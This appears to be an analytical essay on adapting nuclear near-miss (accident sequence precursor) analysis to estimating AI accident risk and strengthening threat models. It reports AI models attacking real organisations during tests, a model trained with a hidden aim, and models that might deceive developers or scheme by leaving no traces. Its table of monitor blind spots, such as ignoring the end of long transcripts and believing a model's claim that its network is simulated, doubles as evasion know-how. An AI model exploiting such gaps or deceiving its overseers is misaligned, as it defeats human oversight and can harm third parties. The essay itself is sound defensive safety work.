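In March 2010, an electrical fault started a fire at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina, and the reactor shut down. The crew reset a relay before isolating the fault, which started a second fire. The pumps that circulate water through the reactor had also lost cooling to their seals, which can leak when hot. Operators restarted the seals' water supply within a minute, but an open valve sent the water elsewhere. They restored a second form of cooling after 13 minutes, about the limit that the NRC's analysts allowed. According to the NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights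 of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, the analysts gave that step an 80% chance of failing, although it had worked. They put the chance of core damage at one in 2,500. A quicker assessment, used to decide how closely to inspect the plant, put it at one in 25,000, according to the NRC's lecture slides, *Retrospective PRA*.

When a fault is discovered before anything triggers it, the analysts calculate how much it raised the chance of core damage while it was present. Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), either kind of event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

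The analysts also have to limit what they imagine going wrong next. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that if analysts combined every event with a burst reactor vessel, a burned-out light bulb in an office would count as a precursor. Analysts therefore screen out most reports early. Hunter's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 165 reports from plants in 2024, of which 24 needed analysis and nine were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection.

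AI developers could measure part of this probability directly by restarting a model from the same point, which is impossible with an event like the fire at Robinson. Anthropic restarted its models this way after they attacked real companies.

### From near misses to an accident rate

Adding up the conditional probabilities and dividing by the operating time gives an estimated accident rate:

$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k c_k$$

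Here $c_k$ is the chance that near miss $k$ would have become an accident, and $T$ is the operating time. Suppose a company runs ten AI systems that control electricity switching, for one year each. One system orders a dangerous switch while the approval step is out of order, and an engineer happens to notice (0.01). Another system's monitor is down for a weekend (0.001). A test password works on live equipment for an hour (0.0002). The estimate is

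$$\frac{0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0002}{10} \approx 0.0011$$

accidents per system-year, or about one in 890 system-years. Without the near misses, ten accident-free system-years would rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year.

The extra precision is only as reliable as the three probabilities, and the first supplies almost 90% of the total. If that probability should have been 0.1, the estimate is too low by a factor of nine. Risk is also concentrated in a few events in real records. Hunter found 74 American precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

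The sum can also count the same danger twice. Suppose an accident requires a dangerous command on a day when the monitor is down. The system sends a dangerous command on 1% of days and the monitor is down on 2%, independently. Over 1,000 days, the company should expect 0.2 accidents. But its analysts would record about 10 dangerous commands, each with a 2% chance of coming when the monitor is down, and about 20 days with the monitor down, each with a 1% chance of a dangerous command. Each group adds 0.2, so the total is 0.4. If an accident happens and the analysts enter it with a probability of 1, they count the same danger a third time.

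One remedy is to decide in advance which events start a path and count only those. Wheatley and colleagues want a stricter definition of a precursor for this reason. Statisticians have also proposed other formulas, and *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares three of them with the plain sum, using American data from 1990 to 1993.

Latent faults cause a different problem, because finding one can raise the risk figures for years long past. If engineers find a fault in 2011 that dates from 2007, the NRC adds its risk to the figures for all five years. Of the precursors from 2003 to 2012, 27% involved faults at least ten years old, and 42% of those dated from the plant's construction. Similarly, an AI company may record few incidents in a year only because nobody has found that year's faults yet.

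### What the nuclear record showed

Minarick and Kukielka (1982) covered 1969 to 1979 in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They chose 529 of about 19,400 reports for close reading and found 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. Human error contributed to about 38% of the significant ones. They estimated one severe accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years, with about half of the risk coming from Three Mile Island. According to the preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

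Sattison (2004) reports in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the estimate fell to about one in 6,000 for 1980 and 1981. Analysts found 58 near misses in those two years, compared with 169 in the previous 11, which Sattison calls about the same number per year (presumably per reactor). But each was less likely to escalate, partly because of repairs after Three Mile Island, so a count of incidents alone would not have shown the improvement.

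The method may not have given warning of Three Mile Island. In a similar event at Davis-Besse in 1977, the operators also failed to recognise a stuck valve. Analysts gave that event a 7% chance of core damage, which would have made it one of the most alarming on record, but they did so in about 1982, after the accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) observes that few engineers in 1977 would have believed that operators could misread such a leak, so an analysis then might well have produced a small number. Current models put the chance of core damage in the Davis-Besse event at about 0.1%, some 70 times lower than the 1982 estimate.

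The answer also depends on who does the calculation. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, compares the NRC's figures with the industry's. The industry's figures averaged 11.8% of the NRC's for the ten worst events of 1969 to 1979, and 12.7% for ten serious violations since 2000. The first average includes Three Mile Island, which the NRC and the industry both put at 100%. The other nine events average about 2%, so the gap narrowed roughly sixfold, although Lochbaum concludes that it has hardly narrowed. The gap is still wide, and plant owners have a reason to argue the numbers down because the NRC uses them to grade violations.

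Wheatley and colleagues used near misses to compare regions. For events outside the United States, they had to infer most of the probabilities from each event's rating on the international severity scale, so those figures are rough.

| Region | Reactor-years per core damage accident, leaving out the region's worst disaster | Including it |
|---|---|---|
| United States, full history | 4,000 | 2,100 |
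| United States, from 1980 | 17,000 | no such disaster |
| Northern and western Europe, and Canada | 9,100 | no such disaster |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 7,100 | 740 |
| Eastern Europe, including the former Soviet Union | 2,100 | 1,100 |

The row for Japan, South Korea and India is the most worrying for anyone relying on this method. Without the events of March 2011, near misses in those countries suggest a risk close to western Europe's, so a regulator who had relied on them would have had little warning of Fukushima.

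### Events that do not fit the model

Near misses can improve a threat model even if nobody trusts the probabilities. Sattison suggests trying to place each event on the existing risk model, which may be inadequate if a notable event doesn't fit anywhere. In 1990, the programme's analysts found 28 precursors and another 53 potentially significant events that they could not practically analyse or knew too little about. In 1997, they found five precursors and no events of the second kind.

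Siu and colleagues looked for such gaps in ten incidents involving storms, floods and lost power. When Hurricane Andrew hit the Turkey Point plant in Florida in 1992, the emergency generators worked, but the storm damaged communications, lighting, vehicles and spare parts, which risk models usually leave out. Workers kept cooling water flowing by cleaning debris from the strainers every hour. They threw chains over fallen power lines to find out whether the lines were live. Food ran out before anyone could clear the roads, and helicopters had to bring more.

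In 2014, rain entered the St. Lucie plant through conduits whose seals had been missing since 1978 and 1982. Inspectors looking for this kind of weakness in 2012 had overlooked the missing seals. Siu and colleagues suggest that the usual statistics for random breakdowns may not suit such faults. A seal that was never fitted is missing from the start until someone notices, so its absence is not a random failure.

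They also point out that the standard calculation allows for more equipment failing at random, but not for a worse storm. The NRC's figure for Turkey Point was about one in 5,000, although the wind damaged a chimney that might have fallen on a building that housed emergency generators. A flood that stops just below vital equipment can be scored as trivial. Similarly, an analyst who studies Claude Mythos 5's malicious package should also ask what would have happened if the package had had a name that thousands of programmers use.

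### Creating small failures on purpose

Silent faults may produce no near misses, so some engineers cause failures deliberately, a practice called fault injection. The best-known example is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that randomly shuts down the company's own servers during working hours so that engineers learn whether the service survives. Yuan and colleagues found that a small test copy of a system is often enough to reproduce a failure.

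Drills do the same for people. Facebook had held many before October 2021, when a maintenance command disconnected its data centres and took its services offline for about six hours. A program that should have blocked the command had a bug. Facebook's engineers said the drills had helped them restore services without an overload, but they had never practised losing the whole network.

A drill can also measure how well a safeguard works when real attacks are too rare to show it. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. AI developers can plant dangerous actions in the transcripts that a monitor reads and count how many it misses. In a more elaborate exercise, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had no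 access to the model's internals or training data.

The evidence that such exercises reduce accidents is mostly anecdotal, like Facebook's story. Companies that hold drills are probably more careful in other ways too, which makes it difficult to compare them fairly with companies that don't. Exercises can also cause harm. Three of Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests, which were a kind of drill, led to attacks on real organisations.

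### What AI developers have to report

The NRC's programme rests on plants' legal duty to report every failure of a safety function. Resident inspectors would notice if plants did not report, and Sattison describes compliance as "virtually absolute". AI has no equivalent, and the main public collections of AI incidents are built from news stories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) combined three of these collections into 9,705 entries, each represented by one media article, to classify how organisations responded. They warn that a reported response may be only a promise. Such entries cannot supply $T$, the operating time, or show which safeguards held.

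Three recent sets of rules require developers to report some incidents to governments, but mainly after harm has occurred. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary but helps companies comply with a binding law. It gives them two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Companies do not have to report a near miss by itself, though a report on a serious incident should mention related near misses.

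California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So the only near miss developers must report is a stylised one, and a monitor that somebody switched off by mistake would not qualify.

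New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version that legislators passed in 2025 counted critical failures of technical or administrative controls as incidents if they showed an increased risk of critical harm, which would have covered some mundane near misses. The final version largely follows California's definition instead.

On a plain reading, none of the three would have required Anthropic to report that its reward code had access to models' reasoning. The attacks from its test network might count as a cybersecurity breach in Europe, but they probably fall outside California's definition because they injured nobody.

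### Rewriting one entry

Suppose a company's threat model contains the entry "monitoring fails to detect misalignment". The entry is true and broad, but it gives an engineer nothing to check. The version below names particular faults and gives, for each, an invented percentage chance that it causes monitoring to miss a dangerous action.

| Latent fault | Trigger | What else fails with it | Check | Chance |
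|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code can read the model's reasoning | A training run penalises admissions of cheating | Every monitor that relies on the reasoning | Change only the reasoning and see whether the reward changes | 1% |
| Alerts go to someone who has left | A real alert arrives | Other alerts that use the same staff list | Send an unannounced test alert every week and time the reply | 1% |
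| Monitor ignores the end of long transcripts | An agent works for longer than usual | Later review, if it uses the same software | Plant a dangerous action near the end of a long transcript | 1% |
| Monitor believes what the model says about its surroundings | The model argues that a real network is simulated | Every monitor that reads the same argument | Compare the transcript with network records the model cannot alter | 1.5% |
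| A stopped monitor still shows as running | A routine software update stops it | The backup monitor, if it gets the same update | Stop the monitor in a test copy and see who notices | 0.5% |
| Unlisted paths | Unknown | Unknown | Compare the list with new incidents | 5% |

The named faults add up to 5%, provided that nobody counts the same missed action twice. The company had no data for the last row, so it set that row equal to the others combined. This is a guess, but the original entry had no figure, and the table now shows that half of the estimated risk comes from paths nobody has named.

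The checks work whether the misaligned model is a patient schemer or merely reckless. The table does not include estimates of how likely either is, so it has to be used as part of a larger threat model that does.

### Testing the list on incidents its writers have not seen

A company can test such a list by having one team write it using only information from before a certain date. A second team would then decide whether the list had covered each incident that became known after that date. An incident should count as covered only if the check beside the entry would have found the fault, because an entry like "something goes wrong with the monitor" would match almost anything. The second team should also record how many checks the list requires, or the writers could score well by listing thousands.

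If the list covers 12 of 20 incidents, and the unlisted faults were as dangerous on average as the listed ones, the unlisted row should be $5\% \times 8/12$, or about 3.3%. But twenty incidents are too few for much confidence. The 95% range for the share covered is 36% to 81%, which puts the unlisted row between about 1% and 9%. Pooling incidents from several companies would narrow these ranges.

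The hard part is keeping the incidents secret from the writers, since people in the field read the news and a language model helping them may have trained on it. Unpublished incidents from another company would be better, but even a rough trial would be informative. Anthropic's risk update of April 2026 would probably fail a test against the incidents the company disclosed that summer, because none of its six pathways would have led anyone to check a supplier's test network.

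Both the test and the table require a company to write down its weaknesses. An attacker who stole the table would know which alerts nobody answers. A company can reduce this risk by restricting access to unrepaired faults and sharing only repaired ones, but others then learn about the faults late. Lawyers may also object that a record of near misses could help someone sue. American aviation reduced a similar fear by having NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collect confidential reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. AI developers have no comparable protection, and if they had to report near misses without it, their staff might learn not to write them down.

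Incidents can also draw too much attention. Sattison thinks the NRC's programme became too narrow because it began just after Three Mile Island, when people wanted to know whether other plants were about to have the same accident. A developer that has just found that reasoning leaked into training could likewise spend a year checking reward code while nobody answers its alerts. Reserving some checks for faults that have never happened would help.

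The bias is reversed for a scheming model. An open network leaves logs that someone can find later, but a scheming model would try to hide its aims by leaving no near misses. A company that based every probability on its incident record would therefore give too little weight to scheming.
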